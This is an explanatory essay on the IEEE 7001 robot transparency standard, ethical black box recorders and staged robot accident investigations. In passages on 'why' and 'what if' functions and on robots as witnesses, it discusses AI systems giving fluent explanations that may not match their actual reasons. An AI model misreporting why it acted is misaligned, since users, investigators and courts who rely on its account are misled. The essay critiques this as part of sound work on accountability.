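Few people will read the constitution or the program of a robot they live with, but many will want to know why it did something, such as refusing to leave the kitchen. If the robot starts a fire, an investigator will want more detail. IEEE 7001 sets out what a robot and its makers should be able to show different people, in levels that an assessor can check. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the levels in a draft of the standard and applies them to two imaginary robots. IEEE approved the final version in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022).

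### What counts as transparency

A survey that Winfield and colleagues cite found transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more often than any other principle. But the guidelines define it in different ways, and too vaguely to test. IEEE 7001 defines *transparency* as the transfer of information from an autonomous system, or from its designers, to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form that is meaningful to the stakeholder.

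Under the standard, information counts as transparency only if it is honest, relevant and understandable to the person receiving it. Suppose a care robot skips a reminder because its program crashed. Giving its user a file of raw sensor readings would not meet the standard, because the file would be useless to her even though it was honest and relevant. The robot would also fail if it said it had let her rest because she looked tired, which she would understand but which would be false. Information from designers also counts, so a manual or a test report can make a robot more transparent.

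*Explainability* is narrower than transparency and refers to the extent to which non-experts can find out about a system's internal state and how it makes decisions. A technical report written for a safety certifier adds to a robot's transparency but not to its explainability.

### Five groups of people

The standard has a separate scale for each of five groups.

| Group | What they need to know | What the robot or its makers provide |
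|---|---|---|
| Users | What the robot will do and how far to rely on it | A manual at the lowest level, answers to questions at higher ones |
| The public and bystanders | That they are dealing with a machine, and what it records | The robot identifies itself; higher levels add warnings and information about data |
| Safety certifiers | Whether the robot is safe and fit for its purpose | A specification and evidence of verification and validation; higher levels may add source code, test materials and details of training data |
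| Accident investigators | What happened and why | Recordings and logs |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | How to interpret an investigation, and how carefully the company worked | Evidence of quality management, ethical risk assessment and governance |

Each scale runs from 0, no transparency, to 5, the maximum achievable. Every level has a requirement, and the assessor decides only whether the robot or its makers demonstrably meet it. The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed robot already had or could easily have. It deliberately made the higher levels harder, and some of them depended on unfinished research.

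People do not always stay in one group. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) cites interviews in which people moved between roles. A nurse may start a cleaning robot in the morning, walk past it in the afternoon and give evidence about it after an accident. The five scales are still a useful checklist, because a company that thinks only about its customers would probably forget accident investigators.

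### The levels for users and investigators

These are the levels for users, as the 2021 paper gives them for robots:

| Level | Requirement for users |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A user manual sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances |
| 2 | The manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function explains the robot's previous action in displayed or spoken text |
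| 4 | The robot has a "what would you do if … ?" function |
| 5 | Not defined |

And these are the levels for accident investigators:

| Level | Requirement for investigators |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A recording device can capture and play back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A data logger records sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs, with the date and time |
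| 3 | As level 2, but the logger also conforms to an open or industry standard and records high-level decisions |
| 4 | As level 3, but the logger also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | As level 4, and the designers give investigators tools to visualise the log |

The user levels are not cumulative. An interactive guide can replace an ordinary manual, so a robot can reach level 2 without level 1. A robot that answers questions might come with neither. A buyer therefore can't tell from "level 3 for users" whether there is a manual, so an assessor has to list every level the robot reaches.

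The investigators' levels are cumulative because each adds to the same body of evidence. A robot's reason for a decision is of little use to someone who cannot see what the decision was or what the sensors detected. Investigators have already had trouble with some driverless cars whose recorders, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, showed what went wrong but not why.

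The paper shortened the draft's wording, and the working group could still change the draft later. Later descriptions mostly agree with the tables. Winikoff and colleagues summarise levels 1 to 4 for users in the same way, but add that level 1 includes information about any data the system uses. They also describe a level 5, a continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, a review for the European Commission, examined the October 2021 draft, which distinguished ordinary users from experts in the field and from maintenance technicians. Winikoff and colleagues still refer to the document by its draft number, so a buyer who wants to put a level into a contract should copy the wording from the published standard, which IEEE provides free of charge.

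### Assessing a robot bear

An assessment of an existing robot is called a *System Transparency Assessment*. Winfield and colleagues carry one out on RoboTED, the imaginary bear whose ethical hazards include deception and over-trust. They assume its makers have added the data recorder recommended in the ethical risk assessment.

| Group | Levels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A manual for parents explains how to use the bear, how to limit addiction, deception and over-trust, how to guard against hacking and how to check that personal data is gone. Parents and children also have an interactive online guide |
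| Public | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when someone switches it on or it wakes from sleep |
| Certifiers | 2 | The bear has a certificate under EN 62115, the European standard for the safety of electric toys. Certifiers can see descriptions of the system and its validation |
| Investigators | 2 | The bear has a data logger |
| Lawyers | 2 | An ethical risk assessment is available |

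The table shows that someone can quickly compare a robot with the standard, but a strict assessor might dispute some of its entries. The requirement for the public follows a proposed law under which a machine would identify itself at the start of any interaction. RoboTED does so only when it starts up or wakes, so a friend who joins the game ten minutes later would hear no announcement. The bear also gets no credit for level 2, which concerns information about the data a robot collects from bystanders, and this is a notable gap because its eyes are cameras.

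The child is the bear's main user, but most of the evidence for users is a manual for her parents. She is also the person most likely to ask the bear why it did something. The bear has a chatbot but no function for answering that question, and the assessment does not explain why.

### Specifying a hospital cleaning robot

A company can also use the levels to write a *System Transparency Specification* before it builds anything. Winfield and colleagues imagine nextVac, a maker of domestic robot vacuum cleaners that wants to sell to hospitals, clinics and care homes. The company first visits such places and talks to staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors. It then writes the transparency specification, drafts a product specification, and assesses the draft's ethical risks using BS 8611. It repeats the process until the design is feasible and addresses the risks.

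| Group | Levels required | How nextVac will meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1, 2 | A full manual on use and maintenance, and an interactive online guide for operators and facilities managers |
| Public | 1, 2 | The robot looks like a machine, shows what it is doing with lights and sounds, and has visible cues to where its sensors are. Public information explains what data it stores |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, descriptions of the system and its validation, and a simulation of the robot |
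| Investigators | 3 | A data logger that records high-level decisions but no personal data |
| Lawyers | 4 | Certified quality management, an ethical risk assessment, ethical governance, and complete audit trails for all three |

The specification also records why nextVac will not provide higher levels of transparency for two of the groups. Users do not need levels 3 and 4 because the robot will have few behaviours, and lights and sounds can indicate these without a complex interface. Investigators do not need levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn.

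Writing these reasons down is perhaps the most useful part of the exercise, because other people can then test them. The reason given for investigators is fairly good. If a robot runs a short, fixed program, an engineer can usually work out from its sensor readings why it turned left. But this reason would no longer hold if a later nextVac update added a learned navigation system, and the company could see from the written reason that it had to revisit the decision. The reason given for users is weaker. A care-home resident can tell from a flashing light that the robot is waiting outside her door, but not why it has been there for 20 minutes.

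Because the investigators' levels are cumulative, level 3 includes the level 1 requirement to capture and play back the robot's surroundings. In a hospital corridor, this would mean recording patients, a privacy problem that the paper does not discuss. nextVac could perhaps record distances to nearby objects instead of video, which would show that somebody was in the way without showing who. It would also need a standard log format for level 3, and in 2021 none existed for robots in general.

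### What a claim of compliance tells a buyer

A robot complies with the standard, as the 2021 paper describes it, if it reaches level 1 for at least one group, so a decent manual alone would be enough. If an assessor gave each of the five groups a single score from 0 to 5, there would be 6⁵ = 7,776 possible results, and all except five zeros would meet the standard.

Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a bare statement of compliance would be misleading, so they propose reporting the whole profile, with the levels and evidence for each group. They also say an ethical risk assessment should determine which levels a robot needs. A music recommender may need very little transparency, while a robot that could injure someone will generally need more. The groups are independent, so a high score for lawyers cannot make up for a missing recorder.

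This remedy works for a buyer who knows what to ask for. A hospital could use its contract to require level 4 for investigators and reject nextVac's reasons for stopping at 3. A parent in a toy shop can't do that and would probably see only the word "compliant" on the box. The remedy also depends on the ethical risk assessment. The manufacturer usually carries this out, and a company that rates its risks as low can justify low levels of transparency.

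Assessors could also disagree about whether a system meets a given level. One might accept a 90-page manual as accessible, for example, and another might not. Soler Garrido and colleagues found the draft well organised and its levels testable, but they wanted more precise definitions of words such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible". They also doubted that it was clear how to assess the highest levels, such as those involving explanations in natural language.

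### Answering "why" and "what if"

At levels 3 and 4 for users, the robot can explain itself. A woman with a care robot could ask why it has just left the room, or what it would do if she fell or forgot her medicine. Over time, the answers should help her predict what the robot will do, so that it does not frighten her and she does not count on help it cannot give.

An engineer could build such functions from components that some robots already have. A robot that follows SLEEC rules can answer a "what if" question by finding the rule that would apply. Under ALMI's repaired rule about falls, the answer would be something like "I would ask if you were okay, and call for help within four minutes if you didn't respond." A robot with a consequence engine could simulate the fall and report which action it would choose.

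To answer questions about the past, a robot needs a record of what it did. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) suggest in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* that the robot's accident recorder could supply this record. They also note that the recorder is supposed to receive data without affecting the robot, and that a robot that consulted its own recorder would break this rule. Keeping a second copy of the log for explanations would avoid the problem.

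The 2021 paper described levels 3 and 4 as beyond the state of the art in robotics. Since then, language models have made it easy to produce a fluent answer to almost any question, but it is much harder to make sure that the answer is true.

Winikoff and colleagues assessed six systems with their own scoresheet, which includes a question about whether explanations match the system's real reasons. They asked ChatGPT for things to do in a city, and it handled a wide range of "why" and "what if" questions better than they had expected, but they found no information on any measures to ensure that its explanations reflected its actual reasons. They also assessed a mobile robot that serves coffee. Its explanations were reliable because they came from a log of its planner's decisions, but its developers had to extract them by hand.

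A robot with ChatGPT's abilities would seem to reach level 3 under a simple present-or-absent test, while the coffee robot would not. The definition of transparency should rule this out, because a false explanation is not honest information. But the level 3 requirement, as published in 2021, includes no way to check honesty. Winikoff and colleagues found the same gap in the standard's example of a medical diagnosis system, where the assessment covers "why" and "what if" questions but not how to check that the answers are right.

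An assessor can fill part of the gap by asking the developers how the robot produces its explanations. It is reassuring if the explanations come directly from the program that makes the decisions, or from its log. If a separate model produces them, the developers need to show that the model agrees with the program.

The assessor can also test the robot's explanations, as Winikoff and colleagues suggest, by looking for two situations in which the robot behaves differently although the reason it gives applies to both. Suppose a care robot turns back at a bedroom door and says it did so because the door was closed. The assessor closes the door again but charges the robot's battery, and this time the robot opens the door and goes in, so the closed door cannot have been the whole reason. If the robot passes many such tests, its explanations deserve more trust, though the tests may have missed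 a misleading one.

### Robots that nobody can fully explain

Winfield and colleagues leave open whether a system such as a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it but cannot understand how the parts produce its behaviour. The answer seems to depend on the group to which the system must be transparent. A company could score well for certifiers by giving them its source code, its test materials and the origin of its training data, but might still be unable to give the user a true reason for a single movement of the robot's arm.

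Assessing a system's parts separately helps when only some of them can be explained. One of the six systems that Winikoff and colleagues examined schedules taxis using a planner and learned components. Its developers could reliably explain the planner's decisions, but the learned component that carried them out provided no explanations. Winikoff and colleagues recommend noting on the scoresheet which answers apply to which part. An assessor could do the same for a household robot in which one AI model plans the steps and another moves the arms. Otherwise, if the robot broke a vase, someone might mistake a plausible account of its plan for an explanation of the arm movement that broke it.

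Winfield and colleagues argue that assessing learning systems is worthwhile even if the result is poor, because it shows what is missing. That seems right, provided the maker publishes the low scores too. Knowing that a system scored level 0 for investigators would be useful to a hospital, but no maker would volunteer that score unless buyers expected to see the full profile.

### Privacy and security

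An explanation can disclose information about people as well as about the robot. If RoboTED explained why it had chosen a particular story, it might reveal to a visiting friend that its owner had been crying the night before. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between transparency and privacy. They also note that secrecy is often a first line of defence against attackers, so publishing how a robot works may help someone break into it.

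Having separate groups makes both conflicts easier to manage. The maker can show its source code to a certifier in confidence and give investigators a log that other people cannot open. The bear could also explain less when it does not recognise the person asking, though that would depend on its face recognition.

Companies can often safely share how they protect data. In the draft's example of a medical decision system, an assessor verifies that patients' information is encrypted and that only a limited list of providers can see it. The patient learns how the hospital protects her records, and their contents stay private.

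### Effects on people who use the robots

In *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, Heinisch, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2024) used the published standard to design a robot's behaviour. In a laboratory made to look like a hardware store, participants asked a robot for advice on a drill, decided whether to open a customer account, and bought a bottle of mould remover. For one group, the robot volunteered information about the drills, gave its sources and offered to explain how the store would use personal data. Before letting go of the bottle, it announced that it was about to open its hand. Signs around the store provided more explanation. For a comparison group, the robot gave details of the drills only on request and referred questions about data protection to a website.

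All 21 people who met the more transparent robot opened an account, compared with 17 of the 22 in the comparison group (77%). They also reported feeling more relaxed and positive. But a third group casts some doubt on the difference in accounts. Its robot behaved as it did for the comparison group until the end, when it dropped the bottle. In this group, 21 of 22 people (95%) opened an account, which brings the total for the two less transparent conditions to 38 of 44 (86%). If transparency had no effect, all six refusals would still fall outside the transparent robot's group about 9% of the time.

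The experiment cannot isolate the effect of the standard either. The transparent robot also gestured more and showed more empathy when it asked for a name, and its conversations lasted over five minutes instead of three and a half. In every group, a hidden operator chose what the robot said. This is a common research method, but a product that worked this way without telling its customers would be unlikely to meet the standard's requirement for honest information.

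Other research links transparency with trust. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) tested a new questionnaire on roughly 900 people. Those in the high-transparency condition trusted the robot more, accepted it more readily and felt less anxious about it. The differences in acceptance, anxiety and moral trust were modest, at 0.30 to 0.44 standard deviations.

Control may matter more than information. *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) compared four versions of a robot coach:

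| Transparency | User control | Robot acts on its own initiative | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Yes | 3.96 |
| High | No | No | 4.10 |
| Low | Yes | No | 4.46 |
| High | Yes | Yes | 4.81 |

People trusted a robot more when they could control it but knew little about it than when it was transparent but gave them no control. On average, control added about 0.6 points to trust and transparency about 0.25. The study covered only four of the eight possible combinations, so these averages do not separate the effects cleanly. Still, they suggest a limit of IEEE 7001, which is mainly about information. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that the draft offered much less on users' ability to intervene in what a system does.

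Users can trust a robot too much. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it, and explanations could have the same effect on a child who already trusts her bear too much. Whether users can predict the robot's behaviour would be a better measure of success than how much they trust it. Researchers could describe ten situations to users, ask what the robot would do in each, and then run the robot to check their answers. A good explanation function should improve users' predictions, including those of when the robot will fail.

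### The standard since publication

IEEE lists the 2021 edition as active, and the edition's entry in the American standards store shows no amendments or corrections (IEEE, 2021). Newer documents cover some of the same topics. ISO/IEC 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), which is also a European standard, provides a taxonomy of the information that makes AI systems transparent. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) describes methods of explanation for different stakeholders and stages of a system's life. IEEE states that its own standard does not advise designers on how to achieve transparency, so a robotics company could use TS 6254 to choose an explanation method.

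In *In Terms of Explainability*, Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) still found no universally applicable definition of an explainable system or guide to building one. They propose including the correctness of explanations in the definition, which would address the problem of fluent but false answers.

IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, whose subjects include transparency, but its certificates are not IEEE 7001 profiles. The transparency criteria that Soler Garrido and colleagues reviewed date from December 2019, two years before IEEE approved the standard. A buyer who receives a certificate should therefore still ask for the levels and evidence for each of the five groups.

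No one seems to have published an independently checked profile of a robot on sale yet. Winfield and colleagues hoped that people would apply IEEE 7001 to real systems and write more precise versions for fields such as healthcare and autonomous vehicles. The standard's working group currently has no active projects, so a hospital that wants exact transparency requirements for a care robot will have to write them itself.

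## Recording what a robot did and investigating accidents

A robot's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, so an investigator needs a record made at the time of the accident. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry an *ethical black box*, a recorder that securely logs their sensor data, actions and decisions. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* says they wanted the law to require one in every robot. They called the recorder ethical because they thought it would be unethical to leave it out, not because it makes ethical judgements.

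The model for a robot's recorder is the flight data recorder, which came into use on larger aircraft in 1958. Modern flight recorders log more than 1,000 quantities, including the autopilot's settings, and typically keep the last 17 to 25 hours of data. Cars have a simpler version that may keep only 30 seconds.

A robot's recorder should log what the sensors detected, what the program decided and what the motors did. Suppose a robot runs over someone's foot. The sensors may have failed to detect the foot, the program may have decided to keep going, or the wheels may have kept turning after the program sent a stop command. Each fault needs a different repair, and an investigator needs all three kinds of data to tell which one occurred.

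Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that a fault in the recorder cannot cause an accident. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021), Winfield describes an early recorder for the e-puck that does not strictly follow this rule, because it sends requests for data to the robot over Wi-Fi and waits for a reply. Too many requests could slow the robot down. A stricter design would have the robot send its data unprompted over a one-way link.

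### The 2022 draft standard

In 2022, Winfield and colleagues published draft 0.1 of an open standard for the recorder, which anyone may use free of charge. It covers the data and their format but not the hardware, so it does not specify, for example, how hot a fire the recorder must survive. The log contains three types of record:

| Record | Number | Required contents | Optional contents |
|---|---|---|---|
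| Meta data (MD) | One | Robot's name and manufacturer; contact details of a responsible person; recorder's name and version | Robot's version and serial number; operator |
| Data data (DD) | One | Number of robot data records; dates and times of the oldest and newest; where to write the next | A field the manufacturer defines |
| Robot data (RD) | As many as fit | Time on the robot's own clock | Motor commands and positions, battery, sensors, images, sound, text commands and replies, decisions, Wi-Fi, fields the manufacturer defines |

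Every record also includes its size, the date and time on the recorder's clock, and a *checksum*, a short code that the recorder calculates from the record's contents. If a memory fault later changes the contents, the checksum no longer matches them.

When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data records first. The draft suggests logging motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten seconds or less often. The recorder logs a user's command when it arrives. In the draft's example, a halt command arrives at 27.1 seconds past the minute, between regular records at 26 and 28 seconds.

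Most fields are optional because robots differ; a vacuum cleaner, for example, may have no microphone. But a robot data record containing only times, a size and a checksum would therefore conform to the draft. It would be better to require each field for every robot that has the relevant part. The serial number should also be compulsory, since a care home may own ten identical robots.

### Reading one record

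The draft includes this sample record from a simple robot with two wheels and eight infrared sensors:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| RD | | This is a robot data record |
| recS | 017:00000nnn | It has 17 fields; the sample leaves the number of characters open |
| ebbD | 2022:04:20 | 20 April 2022 |
| ebbT | 16:40:20:000 | 20 seconds after 4.40 p.m. |
| batL | 255 | Battery level |
| actV | 001:-175.54 | Angle of the left wheel |
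| actV | 002:102.09 | Angle of the right wheel |
| irSe (eight fields) | 0.23 for sensor 6, 0.15 for sensor 7, 0.05 for the others | Infrared readings |
| decC | 0020:obstacle detected | Decision number 20 and the reason for it |
| wifi | 1:255 | Connected, with a good signal |
| chkS | CFA3569A | Checksum |

An investigator would not have the comment beside the decision field, which explains that the robot is turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. The manufacturer chooses what each decision number means, so she would need its list of codes to learn that 20 means "turn left". The readings from sensors 6 and 7 are consistent with an obstacle on one side, but she would need a diagram of the robot to know which side.

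The sample also gives the actual wheel angles but not the angles the program demanded. If the robot had hit the obstacle, an investigator could not have told from this record whether the program had steered badly or a motor had failed to respond.

The sample doesn't follow the draft's rules. It omits the time on the robot's clock, which is required, and gives a Wi-Fi strength of 255 on a scale that ends at 99. Such errors are normal in a first draft, but software that enforced the rules strictly would reject the sample.

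### How much history fits in the memory

With the missing clock field added, the sample record takes roughly 250 bytes. At one record every two seconds, the robot writes 43,200 records a day, or about 10.8 megabytes.

Camera images need far more space. The draft's example uses frames of 307,200 bytes, or one byte per pixel of a 640 by 480 image. Recording one frame every ten seconds produces 8,640 frames a day, or about 2.65 gigabytes. The draft also stores images in hexadecimal, at two characters per byte. If 307,200 bytes is the size before this conversion, the daily total doubles to about 5.3 gigabytes.

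For a memory of *M* bytes, records of *r* bytes and frames of *f* bytes, the recorder therefore holds this many days:

*M* / (43,200*r* + 8,640*f*)

| Memory | No camera | With camera frames | With frames in hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte | 93 days | 9 hours | 4.5 hours |
| 32 gigabytes | 8 years | 12 days | 6 days |

Compressing the images well could make the camera figures several times longer.

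A robot moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in the two seconds between records, and a collision could begin and end in that time. A recorder that doesn't store camera frames could log ten times a second and still keep more than four days of records in one gigabyte, so limited memory doesn't justify the two-second gap.

### Weak points of the draft

An investigator most wants to know why the robot acted as it did, but the decision field is optional, and even a manufacturer that includes it may leave the reason blank. A robot could therefore conform to the draft without reaching the level of IEEE 7001 that requires reasons.

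The checksum detects accidental damage but not tampering. The draft specifies a non-cryptographic code, which anyone can calculate without a secret key. Someone at the manufacturer could change "no obstacle detected" to "obstacle detected", calculate a new checksum and leave no trace. The draft also requires the code to be 64 bits long but allows only eight hexadecimal characters for it, which hold 32 bits.

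A stronger design would sign each record with a secret key and include a code computed from the previous record, so that changing or deleting one record would break the chain. A manufacturer that held the key could still forge the whole chain. To prevent that, the robot could send an outside body a short code computed from each day's log. The code would reveal nothing about the household.

The draft also has no command to stop the robot from overwriting its recorded data after an accident. If a robot that stores nine hours of data keeps running overnight beside a person injured in a fall, it may have erased its record of the fall by morning.

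The plan to let robots answer their users' questions from the log also breaks the one-way rule, unless the robot reads a separate copy.

### Investigating Rose's fall

*Robot Accident Investigation* sets out how a team would use the recorder. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what changes would prevent a recurrence. They gather information, analyse the facts, draw conclusions and make sure any remedies are carried out. The purpose is to learn, and the paper notes that safety-critical industries keep this work separate from assigning blame or legal liability. In aviation, for example, nobody may use information from a major accident investigation to punish individuals or sue organisations.

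The paper adopts *why-because analysis*, a method that Peter Ladkin and colleagues developed. The team lists the relevant events, including things that should have happened but did not. It then draws a graph that works back from the accident through its causes. To check each link, the team asks whether the effect would still have occurred without the supposed cause.

In the paper's fictional example, an elderly woman named Rose lives in a retirement complex with a robot that should call for help if she falls. A neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor, and a paramedic sees the robot wandering aimlessly.

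The investigators photograph the flat and interview Rose, the neighbour, the paramedic, the cleaner and the manager of the complex. They also get a report from Rose's doctor. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard. The cleaner mentions that she wipes the whole robot with disinfectant every week, as the complex requires. The recorder's log for the previous 24 hours shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the hub that links the devices in the flat, and that its camera and navigation sensors were producing bad data. It had made several spoken requests for help with the connection, but only Rose was there to hear them.

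The team concludes that there were two accidents, Rose's fall and the robot's failure to raise the alarm. The robot did not cause the fall. There were four ways in which it could have learned of the fall, and all of them failed:

| How the robot could have learned of the fall | Why it did not |
|---|---|
| It hears Rose call out | She was too weak to be heard more than two metres away |
| Its own sensors detect the fall | Disinfectant had almost certainly damaged them |
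| Sensors around the flat detect the fall | Their data reach the robot through the hub |
| Rose's alarm bracelet alerts it | She had forgotten to wear it, and its signal also goes through the hub |

Even if the robot had detected the fall, it would have needed the hub to call anyone. The team therefore first recommends a backup connection over the mobile phone network. It also recommends that the robot report connection failures to an engineer instead of to Rose, and that the hub be able to make emergency calls itself. The robot should also have more sensitive microphones and remind Rose to wear the bracelet, and the cleaner should stop using disinfectant on it.

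The example also shows why the team has to look at combinations of faults as well as single ones. Even with undamaged sensors, the robot could not have called for help because its connection was faulty, so an investigator who tested each fault separately might conclude that the sensor damage made no difference. If an engineer then repaired only the connection, the damaged sensors could cause the next failure.

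The paper recommends a team of five: an independent lead investigator, independent experts on human-robot interaction and on robots, a senior manager from the place where the accident happened, and a senior engineer from the manufacturer. The manager and the engineer have useful knowledge but also a stake in the findings. In Rose's case, the manager's organisation had ordered the disinfecting. It would be safer for both to advise the team without having a say in its conclusions.

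### Staging accidents with real people

In this fictional case, the same people wrote the clues and the solution. The RoboTIPS project at Oxford and Bristol staged accidents with volunteers and robots to test whether investigators could work out from real evidence what had happened.

The pandemic delayed the first one, so the team began online. Webb, Dumitru and colleagues (2021), in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics*, interviewed 22 people who played the neighbour. A researcher described the scene, showed them drawings, and let them decide what to do. They then had to recall what they had seen. In this version, Rose had bruises that matched an impact with the robot, which gave witnesses a reason to suspect it. The interviews produced detailed testimony without visibly distressing anyone, though people looking at drawings may not react as they would in a real emergency.

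The team staged the accident at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in April 2022, with a Pepper robot and five volunteers. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that two investigators who knew nothing of the plot inspected the scene, read the log and interviewed the witnesses. They correctly deduced the robot's part in the accident, although some of the testimony was unreliable. Two other investigators did the same in the full event that July, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

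In June 2023, the project turned to psychological harm, with a scenario in which a girl had become addicted to her robot dog and a software virus then changed the dog's behaviour and caused her distress. The team acted out only the investigation, not the harm to the girl. The investigators used witness statements and the log to work out why the dog had misbehaved. But a log can reveal a virus more easily than an addiction. It might show that a child played for six hours a day, but her family would have to explain what she had stopped doing.

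### A dropped box and a log full of zeros

The best-documented case is a simulated accident with an *exoskeleton*, a powered frame that a person wears to lift heavy loads. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted it out in February 2024. The frame reads electrical signals from the wearer's muscles and moves his elbows. Its recorder logged 12 values every second, including muscle signals and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

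In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he scuffles with Mike, his supervisor. Mike falls and hurts his back, and says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him. Paul denies it. He ignores advice to take a break and goes back to work before a replacement supervisor arrives. A box then falls on his face and knocks him unconscious. He later says the exoskeleton stopped him from protecting himself with his arms.

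The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which suggested that he had not. However, a fault that day had kept the muscle signals out of the log, so the investigators had little confidence in this finding.

They were much more confident about the falling box. Every value in the log dropped to zero at that moment, so they concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, because the organisers had deliberately disconnected it.

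The zeros in the log could equally mean that the robot had lost power or that the recorder had failed. Winfield and colleagues call them unambiguous evidence of a power failure, but also report a later discussion that raised the second possibility. The group therefore proposed a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. Paul's account of frozen arms supported the power failure explanation, but the zeros would have left more doubt if he had been unable to speak.

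Some of the causes were organisational. Paul's manager had only advised him to stop, and nobody prevented him from working alone. Investigators who relied only on the log would probably have missed these problems. The investigators recommended that instructions to stop be mandatory and that co-workers keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing an exoskeleton. They also recommended a fail-safe so that the arms cannot freeze under load, and an alarm for failed muscle sensors.

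The investigators found the log hard to read and wanted a tool that could plot the values or replay the robot's movements. They also wished they had read it before interviewing witnesses, because they would have asked better questions. But they saw a danger in reading the log first, since it can be persuasive while recording only part of what happened. One solution would be to ask each witness to describe events in their own words, then read the log and interview them again.

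These exercises show that investigators can use a robot's log to find a planted fault, but not how much the log helped, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation of the exoskeleton accident, had also co-written the 2020 procedure. A fairer trial would give outside investigators the same accident, half with the log and half without, and compare their conclusions.

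### Robots and people as witnesses

People describe social robots in ways that can mislead an investigator. Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues report in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that investigators expect witnesses to call a robot "shy" or to say it was behaving oddly, though nobody would expect a flight crew to describe a control system as shy. Such descriptions may still be useful. A witness who thought the robot "did not want" her to enter the kitchen may have stayed out for that reason. The investigator needs to ask what the robot actually did and how the witness's belief affected her behaviour.

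A robot that can talk could also give its own account of what happened. Salvini and colleagues warn that an explanation produced afterwards may not match the real decision, and that a judge may trust a machine too readily. British courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. A care-home resident who disputed a robot's account might therefore need an expert she could not afford. She would be in a weak position if she were suing the manufacturer and her expert needed its help.

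An accident may have no human witness. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about an empty self-driving car that hits a girl on a deserted road. Of the respondents, 73% expected a ban on driving software that cannot recall such a collision.

### No investigator for private homes

If Rose had lived in an ordinary house, no public body would have been responsible for finding out why her robot failed. Winfield and Studley identify this gap, which also exists for robot toys, vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers.

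| Where the accident happens | Who investigates |
|---|---|
| Aircraft | A national agency, such as Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch |
| Self-driving car on an American road | The National Transportation Safety Board, for serious accidents |
| British factory, hospital or care home | The Health and Safety Executive, as the regulator for workplaces |
| Private home | No agency; the manufacturer may investigate if it chooses |

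A care robot can therefore fall under a safety regulator in a care home but not in its owner's house. Winfield and Studley write that a personal care robot in a private house is subject to no regulatory oversight. That is an overstatement if it includes general product safety law, but such law does not provide an investigator. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots meant to support people's wellbeing, still cited the problem.

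The first national agency for investigating air accidents was set up in 1915, and countries later agreed on common rules for investigations. The American board that investigates air accidents also examines crashes of self-driving cars, and it brought its long experience to that work. *Robot Accident Investigation* questions whether the British regulators for workplaces and social care know enough about robots, and recommends that they set up specialist branches.

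American regulators received 10,624 reports about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013, covering 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths in more than 1.75 million procedures. Without an agency to collect reports, there is no comparable count for robots in homes or public places. The 2020 paper could include the case of a security robot that bruised a child's leg in a shopping centre only because a newspaper had reported it.

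A national agency could not investigate every case of someone tripping over a robot vacuum cleaner. Airlines and hospitals investigate minor incidents and near misses themselves and leave major accidents to national bodies. Similarly, manufacturers of home robots could investigate minor cases and report them to a public register, and an independent team could take over when someone suffered serious harm or similar reports accumulated. The fifth EPSRC principle, that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot, would help here because the neighbour who finds Rose needs to know whom to call.

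### Privacy in a recorded home

A recorder that helps to explain a fall also records thousands of hours of ordinary life. In Rose's flat, the log covered the location of Rose and anyone else there. It could show when her daughter last visited or how long the cleaner stayed, and the cleaner's employer might want to see the log. The draft standard has fields for images, sound and the text of conversations. Participants in *Who Owns The Robot?* named misuse of personal data among their main worries about robots at home.

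The draft contains no rules on encryption, on who may read the log or on when to delete it. Overwriting old records provides some protection, but the draft ties the number of records kept to the size of the memory. As the calculation above shows, a 32-gigabyte recorder without a camera would keep eight years of records about someone. A designer who wants to keep only the last 24 hours should set the limit at 43,200 records, however large the memory.

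As with RoboTED, the robot could keep its data on board and store only the last few hours. A designer can reduce storage further by saving images only around a sudden impact, but a robot that detects no impact will then save no images. In Rose's case, investigators needed to explain why the robot had failed to detect the fall.

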